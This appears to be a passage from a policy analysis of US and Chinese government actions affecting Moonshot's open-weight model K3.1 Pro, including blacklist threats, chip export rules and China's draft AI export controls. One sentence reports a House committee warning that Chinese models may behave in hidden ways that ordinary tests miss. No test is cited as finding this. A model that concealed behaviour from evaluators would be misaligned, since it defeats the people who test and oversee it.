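Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding those firms to the Commerce Department's Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list restricts exports to the companies on it. People can still download models from Zhipu, which is on the list.

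*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the US government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. It describes procurement bans and technical defences against distillation instead. A company that sells to the US government should therefore check its contracts before using K3.1 Pro.

On 18 November Reuters reported that officials had still not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Its story, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), describes a proposal to make American companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Such a rule could affect DoorDash, which routes some internal tasks through Kimi, and the coding tool Cursor, whose Composer 2 model began as a version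 of Kimi.

Congress has proposed measures but enacted none. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House report of 20 November recommends building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, and penalising illicit distillation. It also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. No published test is known to have found such behaviour in K3.1 Pro. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, argues that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own machines.

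The most concrete measure is a Commerce Department rule of 16 November, which took effect on 19 November. It restricts sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the Select Committee on the CCP welcomes the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from using the chips remotely. If such use was a loophole until November, some of the use in Thailand that Kratsios described may have been legal, though that would not settle whether the servers were acquired legally.

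The rule doesn't affect existing copies of K3.1 Pro, but it could delay Moonshot's later models. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all access to overseas computing could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

Any future US restriction would probably affect hosts before people who run their own copies. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks a download might count as an exempt transfer of "information". A hosting contract with Moonshot is plainly a transaction, and the Commerce Department has a little-used power to block technology transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries. Sanctions on Moonshot would also forbid Americans to do business with it. A company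 that relies on an American host for K3.1 Pro should therefore have another model ready, or a plan to run the weights itself.

### China's draft export controls

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October, a week before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malware with AI, and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. It is unclear whether a general model that can find flaws would count as such a tool. The draft is very unlikely to have prompted Moonshot to filter its training data, because a week was too short to retrain the model.

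The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs.

K3.1 Pro's weights were not public when the ministry published the draft, but they will be by the time any final list takes effect, so the exemption should cover them. Until then, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It is not known whether Moonshot had to register the November upload, or whether it did. Foreign users who have a copy face little risk from this requirement because it applies to the exporter, but Moonshot may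 need a licence before it can publish the next Kimi model's weights.
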